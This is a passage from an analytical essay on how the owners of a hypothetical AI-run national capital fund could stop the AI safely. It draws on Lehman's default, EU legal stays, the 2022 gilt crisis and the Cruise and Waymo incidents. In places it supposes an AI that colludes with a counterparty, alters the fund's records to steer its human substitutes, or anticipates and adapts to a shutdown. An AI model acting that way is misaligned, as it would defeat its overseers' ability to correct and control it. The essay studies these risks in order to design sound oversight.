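| An event beyond the fund's control prevents payment | Force majeure | After eight business days, or at once if collateral is due |
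| The government puts an administrator in charge of all the fund's assets | Bankruptcy | At once |
| The fund rejects its contracts | Repudiation | At once |

Switching off the AI would probably not qualify as force majeure, because the owners chose to do it and somebody could have made the payment by hand. A freeze passed by parliament would more plausibly qualify as an illegality. But that category excludes a party's own actions, and if the fund is legally part of the state, a bank could argue that the freeze was the state's own action.

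The government's public statements could make things worse. Under the form, a party that admits in writing that it generally cannot pay its debts counts as bankrupt, with no grace period. If the fund issued a press release to reassure people that all payments would resume "in due course", it might come close to making that admission.

A trustee could cause a similar problem by triggering the bankruptcy clause. One who only voted the fund's shares probably wouldn't trigger it, but one who took charge of nearly all the fund's assets could. The clause also covers guarantors, so if the fund had guaranteed a firm's hedges, the firm's bank could then end them even if the firm had paid on time.

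Replacing the AI with another manager is not in itself a default as long as the fund keeps making its payments. But the two sides can agree on other grounds for ending a contract, and a bank that trusted the AI might ask for the right to end it if the owners removed the AI.

### Lehman Brothers, 2008

The parent company of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The bank had more than 900,000 derivative trades under more than 6,000 contracts, according to Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*. Most of the trades belonged to subsidiaries, which filed later, but the parent had guaranteed almost all of them, so its bankruptcy gave counterparties the right to end those trades.

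By 13 November, Lehman's counterparties had terminated 733,000 trades, about three-quarters of the total. Those that owed Lehman money often kept their contracts, because ending them would have meant paying a large sum at once. Some of these also stopped making the regular payments, on the grounds that Lehman was in default. If the fund stopped, each of its counterparties would likewise choose whatever suited it.

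At the end of August, Lehman valued its derivatives at about $22.2 billion in its favour. According to Hedge Fund Law Report, the bankruptcy filing abruptly turned that balance into a net debt.

A counterparty could end a trade with Lehman by sending a letter, but settling it could take years. Lehman's administrators had to match their records with each counterparty's, value every trade and agree on a sum. They had settled 6 per cent of the contracts by July 2009, 46 per cent by September 2010 and 84 per cent by the end of 2012. Valuation caused many of the disputes. Lehman said that the Japanese bank Nomura had owed it $484 million, but then changed its method of calculation and claimed $217 million from Lehman.

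Fleming and Sarkar cite a report that put the loss from Lehman's abrupt bankruptcy filing at up to $75 billion, but also note an opposing view that Lehman lost little on its derivatives because the court later overturned some inflated claims. They and a colleague estimated on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, that the bankruptcy destroyed $46 billion to $63 billion of value, or 15 to 21 per cent of Lehman's assets.

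Much of this would not apply to a national capital fund. The largest item, $23 billion, came from Lehman's broken relationships with companies that had used it to issue shares. Up to $19 billion more was the cost of Lehman's decline before it filed for bankruptcy, though according to Liberty Street Economics, some of that may reflect general economic distress or gains to other firms. The remaining $21 billion is more relevant. It includes $6 billion in fees and $15 billion in losses because creditors could not use their money while they waited.

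Lehman went bankrupt in 2008 but made its first payment to creditors only in April 2012, and outside creditors eventually got back about 31 per cent of their claims. Liberty Street Economics' *Creditor Recovery in Lehman's Bankruptcy* (2019) calculates that the delay reduced this to between 21 and 26 per cent in 2008 values. A fund with 3 trillion in shares should be able to pay its creditors in full, so they would have less to dispute, but they would still have to agree on thousands of valuations.

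Lehman's American brokerage fared much better. It did not file for bankruptcy with its parent on 15 September, and the Federal Reserve lent it between $20 billion and $28 billion a day for three days to keep it operating. Barclays then took over the lending and bought the business a week after the parent filed. The brokerage's customers recovered all of their claims, worth almost $190 billion, and about half of the claims were resolved quickly by moving accounts to solvent brokers. The comparison with the derivatives is not quite fair, because the customers' claims went through a separate procedure designed to return their property. Even so, Fleming and Sarkar conclude that the customers would have faced long delays without the Fed's loans.

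Lehman had barely planned for bankruptcy, partly because its managers feared that planning would make bankruptcy more likely. The owners of a national capital fund don't have that excuse, because they can publish their plans for a stop years in advance without suggesting that the fund is in trouble.

### A short legal stay

After Lehman Brothers collapsed, governments wanted time to rescue or sell a failing bank before its counterparties ended their contracts. *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lets the authority in charge of a failing bank impose a stay, a temporary ban on ending contracts. The stay can last until midnight at the end of the business day after the authority publishes a notice. If the notice came out on a Friday evening, the ban could therefore last until the end of Monday.

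The bank must keep making payments and deliveries and providing collateral during the stay. Counterparties cannot end their contracts just because the authorities have taken over, but the stay does not prevent them from doing so if the bank misses payments.

*Article 69 Power to suspend certain obligations* (2014) separately lets the authority suspend the payments themselves for the same period. Anything that falls due during the suspension is payable as soon as it ends. *Extending the moratorium tool*, a paper from the European banking industry group AFME, lists the exceptions, which include eligible deposits and money owed to central banks, clearing houses and payment systems. A clearing house stands between the two sides of many standard derivatives, so a bank must keep paying on those even during a suspension.

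The stay is short because its main purpose is to give the authority time to move the contracts to a sound institution. After the transfer, a counterparty can end a contract only if the new owner defaults. If the contract remains with the failing bank, the counterparty can generally end it when the stay runs out.

In 2017 the EU considered suspending payments for much longer. ISDA (2017) calculated that the proposals, combined with the existing stays, could hold up payments or terminations for 10, 12, 27 or more working days. Counterparties that expect a suspension to trap them for a month have good reason to leave at the first rumour of trouble.

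The United States has a similar rule. The U.S. Code's *Powers and duties of the Corporation* lets the FDIC take over a failing financial company and run it with all the powers of its directors and shareholders. If the company had guaranteed a subsidiary's contracts, the agency can keep those contracts in force by moving the guarantee to a sound company within one business day or by giving the counterparties other adequate protection, according to FDIC (2012). Such a rule could have preserved many of Lehman's trades.

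The law firm White & Case (2019) points out that a foreign court might ignore an American stay, so regulators wanted banks to accept the stay in their contracts. The Federal Reserve Board's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important U.S. Banking Organizations* (2017) describes its proposal for the largest banks, and a matching FDIC rule covers derivatives, repos and securities lending, including contracts with foreign counterparties. ISDA also published protocols that let a firm add such terms to its existing contracts with every other firm that signs, without renegotiating each one.

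### Could a stay cover a public fund?

The EU's directive applies to banks and investment firms, and a national capital fund would probably be neither. But the EU has already extended the idea to clearing houses. Better Regulation's *Article 57 Power to temporarily suspend termination rights* gives the text of that rule, which allows a similar one-day stay, again on condition that payments continue. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for a public fund.

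In the United States, what counterparties can do might depend on the fund's legal form. The U.S. Code's *Orderly Liquidation Authority* excludes "a governmental entity", so it would not cover a fund set up as a government office, but it might cover one set up as a financial company, even if the federal government or a state owned most of it. Even then, the Treasury would have to determine that the company was in default or in danger of it. A rich fund whose only problem is a faulty AI might not meet that test until it had already missed payments.

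A country with a national capital fund would therefore need its own law making the emergency stop trigger the stay. The law would work best for domestic contracts. Foreign banks often insist on English or New York law, and courts there might not recognise another country's stay. For this problem, the European Banking Authority's draft *Regulatory Technical Standards on the contractual recognition of stay powers under BRRD* specify a clause for contracts under foreign law, in which the counterparty agrees to recognise the stay. The fund could ask for a similar clause.

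Being part of the state would otherwise give the fund little protection, because anyone who signs ISDA's form gives up, as far as the law allows, a state's usual immunity from lawsuits and from the seizure of its assets.

A stay would also be much too short to repair an AI. One or two business days might be enough for people or another system to take over the payments, but only if they had prepared for it.

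### Britain's pension funds, September 2022

Collateral calls can force sales within days, even when everyone involved is at work and nobody has triggered a stop. Many British pension schemes have promised to pay their members fixed pensions decades from now. To match these promises, they invest in funds that hold long-term British government bonds (gilts) and borrow through repos to buy more.

Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, explained the danger to Parliament using the example of a fund that had borrowed half the value of its gilts. In round numbers, suppose the fund owns £100 of gilts and owes £50. If the gilts lose 30 per cent of their value, its assets exceed its debt by only £20, down from £50. To bring its debt back to half the value of its gilts, it must repay £30 by selling gilts or £15 with new cash.

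On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large fiscal plans, and investors began selling gilts. The yield on 30-year gilts, which rises when their price falls, went up by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days. That was three times the rise in almost any earlier three-day period, according to *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023). The funds had to meet margin calls, and many could not get cash from the pension schemes quickly enough. Funds that pooled the money of many small schemes had the most trouble.

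On Monday 26 September, fund managers warned the Bank of England that they might soon have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. By Tuesday evening, several funds expected to start winding up the next morning. The banks that had lent to them would then probably have sold the gilts held as collateral, pushing prices down further and setting off more margin calls.

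The Bank began buying gilts on Wednesday, and the 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. For the final week of purchases, the Bank doubled its limit per auction to £10 billion, as Cunliffe (2022) reported in a second letter. It had bought £19.3 billion of gilts by 14 October, far less than the £65 billion it had initially offered to buy, and had sold them all by 12 January 2023.

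Some of the pension schemes might have gained from the fall in gilt prices, because it also reduced the value of the pensions they had promised. They were in trouble because they could not move cash within a few days, and a stopped fund might not be able to either.

A national capital fund need not borrow as heavily as these funds did, and with little debt and few hedges it would receive few margin calls. But even a relatively small demand for collateral could cause trouble. The sales that the Bank feared amounted to just over four days of normal trading. In the illustrative country, that would be about 83 billion of shares, or less than 3 per cent of the fund's holding. News that the owners had switched off the manager of most of the country's capital would probably also move prices, and so trigger margin calls while nobody was there to answer them.

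The Bank of England could help because the funds were selling government bonds, which central banks routinely buy. A central bank would find it harder to rescue a fund whose lenders were selling shares in thousands of companies.

### Keeping existing contracts paid

An emergency stop should prevent the AI from making new contracts but leave a person or another system able to pay what the fund owes on existing ones. Whoever takes over payments would need an up-to-date list of the fund's obligations, enough cash and government bonds to cover a week of unusually large payments, and authority to release them the same day. Paying a disputed margin call and arguing about it afterwards would usually cost less than losing the contract.

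The exception is a fault in the contracts themselves. If the AI had spent a month signing ruinous hedges, or had colluded with a counterparty, paying automatically would add to the damage. The owners would want to hold those payments back while people checked them, which would require a law or contract clause that kept the counterparties from terminating their contracts. A stay like the EU's would not be enough, because it lets counterparties terminate if the payments stop. The owners would also need a power to suspend payments, limited to the suspect contracts so that the fund's other counterparties had no reason to panic.

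The fund could also negotiate a longer grace period, such as five business days after a missed margin call. Banks would probably charge for this or ask for more collateral upfront, because prices could move a long way against them in that time, as they did within three days in September 2022.

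## In what state could the fund safely be left?

Paying what the fund already owes would keep most of its contracts in force, but somebody must also decide what happens to its shares, loans and votes while the AI is off. In engineering, a machine's safe state is the condition it should end up in after a fault. For many machines, the safe state is off. A train's air brakes need pressure to stay released, so if a hose breaks, the brakes come on and the train stops. A stationary train on a protected track can usually stay there for hours without anybody getting hurt.

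An aircraft's flight controls cannot safely be switched off before it lands, so designers duplicate them and let a spare take over from a part that fails. This design is fail-operational, which means that it keeps an essential function running after a fault.

Once a trading desk has cancelled its orders and closed its positions, it can stay shut for a year, and only its owner will be worse off. A national capital fund needs a different safe halted state, meaning a condition in which its owners could leave it after a stop without serious harm building up.

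### The stop button in European and Californian law

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it, for example by pressing a stop button, and the interruption must leave the system halted "in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*.

The article does not define a safe state. It applies to the AI system, not the fund, so an AI fund manager could comply while the fund was in trouble. If the program finished its last calculation, saved its records and sent no more orders, it would have halted safely, but nobody would answer the next morning's margin call. The article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Families being left without money for food might count as such a risk, but a change in who controls a company probably would not.

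The article might not apply to an AI fund manager. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. These examples don't include running an investment fund, though a manager that lends money does something close to credit assessment. The EU has also postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

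The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closer to addressing the problem. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down promptly and completely, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they did so. Its definition of such infrastructure included systems whose loss would badly damage the state's economic security, so a fund that owned most of California's businesses would surely have qualified. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

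The clause was weak, though, because a developer only had to consider the disruption "as appropriate" and could then go ahead without arranging for anyone to take over. A full shutdown would also have covered every copy of the model that the developer controlled. If a national capital fund rented its manager from a technology company, it could have lost that manager because of something another customer's copy had done. The bill did require developers to set out in advance when they would order a full shutdown and to publish a redacted version of their plans, so the fund's owners might have had some idea of what to expect.

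### What keeps running after a reactor shuts down

Neither law specifies what should keep running after the stop. Nuclear engineers have to specify this for a reactor, because it is dangerous if everything in it stops at once.

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting atoms. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of atoms already split are radioactive and keep giving off heat, which operators cannot switch off. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives the example of a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts, which still produces about 70 megawatts, or 7 per cent, immediately after shutdown. This may fall to about 2 per cent within an hour and 1 per cent within a day. It then falls much more slowly and is still significant weeks or even months later.

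In a large plant producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, one per cent is still 30 megawatts (Touran, 2011). If the cooling stops, the fuel can melt and may release radioactive material. A reactor's safe state therefore has the reaction stopped but the cooling still running. American regulators check that this is possible when they review a plant's design. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan 9.2.5 Ultimate Heat Sink* covers the source of cooling water, such as a lake, a river or the ocean, that would carry the heat away after a normal shutdown or an accident.

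A national capital fund could be designed to stop like a nuclear reactor, in which control rods end the reaction while cooling continues. Its owners would want to end the AI's decisions at once, while margin calls, loan renewals and payments to citizens continued on equipment that the AI did not control.

After a shutdown, a reactor gets easier to manage because its decay heat is greatest in the first hours, but a stopped fund might get harder to manage. Some of the fund's obligations would fade as decay heat does, since its last share purchases would settle within a day or two and its hedges would expire over the following months. But the illustrative fund would still have about 0.8 billion of loans to renew every working day and would need 10 billion for citizens every month. The people looking after it might have a quiet first day, then face a growing number of decisions that no procedure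 covers, such as which failing firms to rescue.

### Driverless cars that stopped in the wrong place

Driverless cars show how hard it is to choose a safe state in advance. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the taxi to pull over after a side impact, so it moved again, dragging the woman about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled the software in November.

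After this crash, pulling over was far more dangerous than staying still, although it is usually safer than blocking a lane. The software's assessment of the crash was too poor to distinguish this case from the usual one.

Two years later, some of Waymo's driverless taxis added to traffic congestion by stopping in the road. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation before going on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a sudden rise in these requests created a backlog. Some cars stayed where they were while they waited for an answer.

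During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand, and a city supervisor described fire trucks and buses stuck behind them. Waymo said at a hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, according to a summary by SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency.

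Each pause might have been reasonable for a single car. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and says they worked in smaller outages. They caused trouble when many cars needed help at once.

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip should reach a state that the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the standard should set minimum requirements for this state. Smith adds that a car that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation. Smith also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking each other, a problem that may be hard to resolve if Waymo's system treats each car as independent.

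The Cruise accident is a reason not to give the fund an automatic response, such as selling shares, that is safe only if the software identifies the emergency correctly. But the blackout is a reason not to make everything wait for a person's approval. If the average loan were 2 million, the illustrative fund would have 400 renewals a day. A staff that could review 100 a day would have 6,300 firms waiting after 21 working days. The fund therefore needs a harmless default for unanswered requests, and for most loans that default would be an extension.

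Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves. The fund has no equivalent state in which it wouldn't disrupt others.

### What the fund's owners would need

The failures described so far, from Libya's idle cash to Lehman's terminated contracts, suggest five criteria for a safe halted state:

- The fund keeps its value, after allowing for inflation.
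- Nobody gains lasting control of companies because of the stop.
- Counterparties, borrowers and citizens get what the fund owes them on time.
- The owners can restart the fund, under the same AI or another manager, with roughly the shares, contracts and choices it had before.
- The suspect AI cannot trade, vote, lend or pay, and cannot steer whoever does, for instance by altering records that they rely on.

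These criteria can conflict. The surest way to take all power from the AI is to block every payment, but then the fund cannot meet its obligations. How much the owners should give up to keep the AI out depends on why they stopped it. If it had received bad price data, they could reasonably let it draft a list of payments for people to check. If they thought it was working against them, they could not trust even its list of the fund's debts, and it would be worth losing some money to do without the AI.

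### Selling everything for cash

A trading desk reaches its safe state by selling what it holds. The illustrative fund has shares worth 3 trillion in a market where 20 billion changes hands each day. If its sales made up a tenth of each day's trading, it would sell 2 billion a day and take 1,500 trading days, or about six years, to finish.

The fund would also need buyers for 500 billion of shares a year. The country's other shareholders own another 2 trillion, which pay them 80 billion a year in dividends at a 4 per cent yield. If they spent all of this on the fund's shares, they could buy 16 per cent of those on sale. Even if citizens added every payment they received from the fund, 120 billion a year at first, the total would cover only 40 per cent. The buyers would have to borrow the rest, and the country's main lender would be the fund itself, which would have just stopped its manager.

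Foreign investors might have the money, but they would then own much of the country's industry. Prices would probably fall too. An average fall of 10 per cent over the whole sale would cost the fund 300 billion, or two and a half years of payments to citizens.

The sale would take six years, but the fund would lose control of the companies long before it ended. Selling the first 500 billion would take a year and cut the fund's stake in each firm from 60 to 50 per cent, ending its majority. If the owners repaired the AI in the second year, they would have to buy those shares back from investors who knew they wanted them. Someone would also have to run the sale, and if the AI ran it, the owners would not have stopped the AI.

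A careful owner may choose to sell very slowly, as the Bank of Japan has. To stimulate the economy, Japan's central bank bought exchange-traded funds (ETFs), baskets of shares that trade like a single share. By 2025 it held roughly 7 per cent of the Japanese stock market through them, according to Northern Trust's *The Bank of Japan Prunes Its Portfolio*. That September it announced it would sell about 330 billion yen of ETFs a year, measured at the price it had paid. Adnkronos' *BOJ Decides to Sell ETFs, J-REITs* (2025) put this at around 0.05 per cent of all trading in the market. The bank's governor, Kazuo Ueda, said the sale would take more than 100 years, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Underlying Inflation Approaching 2 Pct* (2025).

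The bank has since decided to sell faster. From January 2027 it will each year sell ETFs that it bought for about 860 billion yen, worth about 2.46 trillion yen at market prices. EconoTimes' *Bank of Japan Raises ETF Sales Pace, Cutting Exit Estimate to 43 Years* (2026) reports that this cuts the bank's estimate of the time needed to finish selling from 112 years to 43, and that the sales amount to about 0.1 per cent of trading. The bank said that its sales so far had caused no significant disruption. Trading had also grown so much that the market could absorb more than the old pace of sales, according to Gehrke (2026), in *BOJ Holds Policy Rate at 1.25%, Doubles Down on Balance Sheet Unwinding*.

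The Bank of Japan could probably sell much faster still. Its estimate implies that it paid about 37 trillion yen for the ETFs it has left. *Unrealized Profit on BOJ-Held ETFs Hits Record High* (2026) puts its gain on them at 76.2 trillion yen at the end of September 2026, so they were worth about 113 trillion. If the bank did a tenth of the market's trading, as in the example above, it could sell them all in under six months. It has chosen to sell at a hundredth of that pace, or 0.1 per cent of trading. At that rate, the illustrative fund would take 600 years to sell its shares.

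Northern Trust warns that faster sales could set off a wider fall in prices. In 2021 the Bank of Japan moved from ETFs that track the Nikkei share index to ones that track the Topix index. Northern Trust writes that this alone made the Nikkei fall 6 per cent over the next four sessions.

The bank's holding may even grow in value while it sells, because the new sales come to about 2.2 per cent of the holding each year and share prices may rise faster than that. The Council on Economic Policies' *The Bank of Japan Must Define a Strategy for Its ETF Holdings* made the same point about the original plan.

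The Bank of Japan owns about 7 per cent of Japan's stock market, against the illustrative fund's 60 per cent, and it still expects to be a large shareholder for decades. The Bank is not selling in an emergency, so its timetable does not show how fast a desperate owner could sell. Even so, the owners of a national capital fund would have to plan for a stop during which the fund kept nearly all its shares.

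### Freezing everything

A complete freeze would take all power from the AI immediately and leave the shares in the fund's name. It might be the best choice for a few hours or over a weekend, because little falls due then and people need time to find out what has gone wrong.

After that, the freeze fails most of the criteria. Like a Waymo car waiting at a dark traffic signal, the fund would do little harm at first but would later obstruct others. Libya's frozen cash lost purchasing power, the Fortenova owners whose stakes were frozen lost control, and banks could close out the fund's hedges within days. The fund's owners could lift the freeze at any time, but they could not undo all of its effects, because a bank would not have to restore a contract it had ended and a bankrupt borrower would stay bankrupt.

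### Carrying on with the last plan

The owners could instead keep the fund running without the AI. If the AI proposed a plan of loans, investments, votes and payments each quarter, and the owners stopped the AI halfway through the quarter, people or a simple program could carry out the rest of the plan. Builders would get their instalments, firms would get the new loans they were counting on, and counterparties would hardly notice a change.

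The plan may be unsafe because the AI wrote it. The owners may not know when the fault began, and their approval does not prove that they understood everything in the plan. Going back to something that worked before is not always safe either. When Knight Capital's staff went back to the old code, they spread the fault to seven healthy servers.

A plan also goes out of date. If the plan committed the fund to lending 20 billion to housebuilders and house prices collapsed a month later, whoever was carrying it out would have no authority to hold the money back. Cruise's taxi had the same problem when it followed a sensible procedure in a situation the procedure did not fit. The plan would also run out at the end of the quarter.

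The owners could reduce these risks by carrying out only the parts of the plan that the fund had already signed contracts for. They would still pay the builder's next instalment, for example, but would not start the next power station.

### Holding and maintaining under fixed rules

A fund that did this would neither buy nor sell shares, and would handle everything that could not wait by following a few rules its owners had written in advance. It would pay what it owed on existing contracts, extend loans as they fell due, let firms draw on their credit lines up to the agreed limits, and repeat last month's payment to citizens. At shareholders' meetings it would cast the default votes described earlier, which keep the existing directors and block mergers and new shares. It would put any spare cash into short-term government debt.

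The illustrative fund could afford this without selling anything. The 120 billion a year it receives in dividends matches its payments to citizens, and extending a loan takes no new money because the borrower already has it. But if every firm paid its whole dividend in June, the fund would have to set aside 110 billion after that month's payment to cover the next 11 months, and whoever took over would need access to that money. In countries where shareholders approve dividends, the default vote would also have to approve one, perhaps at last year's level, or the fund would eventually run out of money to pay citizens.

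The fund would also need a cash reserve for its credit lines, because firms that heard about the stop might borrow as much as they could while they still had the chance. If they had 30 billion of unused credit and drew half of it in the first week, the fund would need 15 billion in cash. Adding one month's payments to citizens brings the total to 25 billion, less than 1 per cent of the value of the fund's shares.

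The main cost of a three-month stop would be bad loans. About 50 billion of lending would fall due in that time. Suppose a competent manager would have refused to renew 5 per cent of it, or 2.5 billion, and the fund lost half of that by extending the loans. The loss would be 1.25 billion, or less than four days of payments to citizens. These percentages are guesses, but even four times the loss would equal only half a month's payments. Some of the borrowers would have defaulted anyway if the fund had demanded its money back.

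Over a longer period, people would start to exploit the rules. The owner of a failing firm could run up further losses, knowing that the fund would extend the firm's loan. If the rules included buying or selling shares on fixed dates, other investors could trade ahead of the fund, so it is safer for the fund not to trade.

Fixed rules keep power from the AI only if it did not write them and cannot change the data they use. A program that paid every debt on a list would also pay a false one that the AI had added the week before. The owners would need a separate copy of the fund's records, which they could check against those of its banks and borrowers. They could also have a person approve any large payment to a new recipient. Requiring approval for every payment would create the kind of backlog that held up Waymo's cars.

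The Bank of Japan's experience is some evidence that a large owner can preserve value by holding its shares. The bank stopped buying ETFs in March 2024 and began selling them only in January 2026, and by the following September it had a record gain. But other shareholders held most of the votes in Japanese companies, and those companies did not rely on the bank's ETFs for loans, so its experience does not show whether the default votes or the automatic loan extensions would work.

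### A caretaker for the exceptions

Some decisions do not fit a rule. A hedge may expire in the second month of the stop, and replacing it would require a new contract at a new price. A borrower may turn out to be a fraud. The AI may also have left a deal half finished, such as a swap in which the fund has delivered its shares in one company and is still waiting for shares in another.

A caretaker, a person or organisation with temporary authority over the fund, could handle all of these. But a caretaker with all four of the manager's powers would control 60 per cent of the votes in every firm, and rivals would have good reason to fight over the job, as they did at Libya's fund. Appointing a caretaker also doesn't settle what state the fund will be in, since one caretaker might hold the shares and another might sell them. If the owners gave the caretaker authority only over decisions that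 the rules did not cover, the fund could hold and maintain its assets and still have someone to deal with surprises.

| Halted state | Value kept? | Control unchanged? | Obligations met? | Reversible? | AI without power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling to cash | No, prices would fall | No, the majority goes in a year | Yes, if buyers appear | No | Only if someone else runs the sale |
| Freezing everything | For a short time | Not once meetings fall due | No | Partly | Yes |
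| Last approved plan | If the plan is sound | If the plan is sound | Until the plan runs out | Mostly | No, the AI wrote the plan |
| Caretaker with all powers | Depends on the caretaker | No, the caretaker gains it | Yes, if ready to start | Depends on the caretaker | Yes |
| Holding and maintaining | For some months | Mostly, but directors gain | Yes, for existing obligations | Mostly | Yes, with separate records |

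Holding and maintaining comes closest to a safe halted state. It meets none of the criteria perfectly, but the problems it causes build up slowly, and the owners could repair most of them later. For example, they could replace a weak director at the next meeting, or stop lending to a bad borrower when the loan next fell due. It would be harder to buy back control of a company after selling it, or to restore a bank's confidence after a default.

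With rules alone, the fund could probably stay in this state for one to three months before growing firms ran short of credit. A caretaker who could approve new loans and rescue a company in urgent need of capital might extend that to about a year. By then the fund would have automatically backed the existing directors at every company's annual meeting, and doing so for a second year would be hard to justify. The owners would then have to restart the AI or appoint a permanent replacement.

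These estimates assume an otherwise healthy economy. In a recession, thousands of firms might need new money in the same month, and extending their old loans would not be enough. Like Waymo's remote staff, the caretaker would then get more urgent requests than anyone could answer. The fund's owners could prepare by letting every borrower automatically borrow an extra, say, 5 per cent of its existing loan. That would cost the illustrative fund up to 30 billion, or a quarter of a year's dividends, and some of the money would go to firms that were going to fail anyway.

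## Who or what would run the fund while the AI is stopped?

Much of the harm described so far came from stopping an owner rather than a manager. The UN froze Libya's fund itself, the EU froze the votes of Fortenova's owners, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. If the owners of a national capital fund switched off the AI and someone else took over the same morning, the fund could go on voting, lending and paying. The stop might then affect the rest of the economy hardly more than stopping a trading desk would.

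This objection is legally sound, as Norway's separation of owner and manager shows, but whether it holds in practice depends on the substitute operator, meaning the people, fixed rules or second system that run a function while the AI is off. Owners who start looking for one after the stop will be too late for the first loans, which fall due the next working day.

### What a substitute needs in advance

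A substitute needs its own access to the fund's bank accounts and voting systems, because the AI might hold the passwords in daily use or be able to change them. It also needs a recent copy of the fund's records and legal authority that begins the moment the AI stops. Without that authority, payments could have to wait for a court, as American food benefits did in 2025.

Putting a trustee in charge of all the fund's assets could trigger the bankruptcy clause in the fund's contracts. The owners would do better to appoint the substitute as a second manager years in advance, and to give the banks the substitute's name and signatures.

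| Substitute | How soon it could start | What it would do best | What is hardest to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | Within a day, if the fund already employs them | Doubtful loans and unusual votes | Keeping enough people in practice |
| Fixed rules | At once | Payments, loan renewals, holding shares | Records that the AI cannot alter |
| A second AI | At once | New loans and complicated contracts | Making sure it does not share the fault |
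| Outside managers | In days if under contract, otherwise months | Voting and looking after shares | Spare capacity without conflicts of interest |

Running the fund with human staff while the AI is stopped might take 500 people. If one trained person can handle five loans a day, the illustrative fund's 400 daily renewals would take 80 people. If the fund also votes at 50,000 companies, and 600 of them hold meetings on each of the busiest spring days, voting would take another 60 people at ten meetings each. The rest would handle payments, hedges and failing borrowers, and cover for holidays. At 150,000 each, the 500 staff would cost 75 million a year, which the fund earns in dividends in about five and a half hours.

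The fund could follow **fixed rules**. Many ordinary funds track an index, which usually means holding each company in proportion to its market value. The illustrative fund already does this because it owns 60 per cent of every firm. If one firm doubles in value, so does the fund's stake in it, and nobody has to trade. A tracking rule would require action only when a firm issued shares or someone founded a new firm. Renewing loans on their existing terms would cover most of the lending, leaving the fund in the hold-and-maintain state described earlier.

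Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, similarly argue that central banks should commit to rules in advance. They expect AI to shorten financial crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, leaving no time for a committee to meet, so they suggest emergency lending that starts automatically when market indicators cross a set threshold. A bank's trading AI would then have less reason to sell in a panic, because the bank could count on the central bank's help. The fund's borrowers might likewise stay calm if they had read the renewal rule before the stop. Such rules invite abuse, which Danielsson and Uthemann would limit by requiring collateral.

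**A second AI** could do nearly all of the first one's work, including new lending, but both might develop faults at the same time. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault in any year, and their faults are unrelated, both will have one in the same year about once in 400 years. If half of the first system's faults also affect the second, that rises to about once in 40 years.

Shared faults are likely because there are few suppliers. Danielsson and Uthemann expect most institutions to get their AI from a handful of vendors, whose systems often learn from similar data. Buying from a different vendor would help, but perhaps less than it seems. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium noted in February 2026 that AI systems can fail together even when their models differ, because they depend on the same infrastructure.

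The fund could also run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where no vendor could change or withdraw it. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks would gain transparency and control this way, though the system would probably be less capable. That seems acceptable for a substitute that mainly has to keep things as they are.

Outside investment firms could run the fund while the AI is stopped. In the illustrative country, these firms already look after private investors' 2 trillion of shares, so taking on the fund's 3 trillion would give them two and a half times as much to manage. They would also have a conflict of interest, since they could use the fund's 60 per cent of shares to favour companies in which their other clients had invested. If they relied on the same AI as the fund, the owners' reason for stopping the fund's AI would also apply to theirs.

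### Can an institution switch off an AI it depends on?

In *AI and financial stability*, the economist Danielsson (2025) argues that financial firms cannot simply turn off their AI systems. A circuit breaker only suspends trading, but other systems may depend on the AI, so shutting it down could cause more disruption than it prevents. AI systems at different institutions may also interact, and an AI may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it.

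Danielsson thinks firms reach this point gradually. They first give the AI simple tasks, and when it does those well, they trust it with harder ones. If it saves enough money, it becomes essential, whatever senior managers originally wanted. Danielsson does not believe firms that promise to always keep a human involved, because competitors who drop the human will have an advantage.

The AI Consortium members who asked whether a kill switch could block payments had a similar worry, but they spoke for themselves, not for the Bank. Neither they nor Danielsson described a shutdown that had gone wrong, so their warnings, though sensible, are predictions.

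The prediction about competition applies less well to a national capital fund. A bank that keeps 500 people it does not need today may lose business to one without them, but the fund has no rival that could take its shares. Pressure to cut the staff would come from voters and politicians who saw an idle department and wanted the money for higher payments. The owners could resist, since 75 million is only 0.06 per cent of the fund's dividends.

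Speed is also less of a problem for the fund than it would be for a bank. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that people cannot effectively oversee an AI that works at machine speed. Nobody could replace such a system in fast trading, but the fund does not have to trade during a stop, and a large enough staff can renew 400 loans a day.

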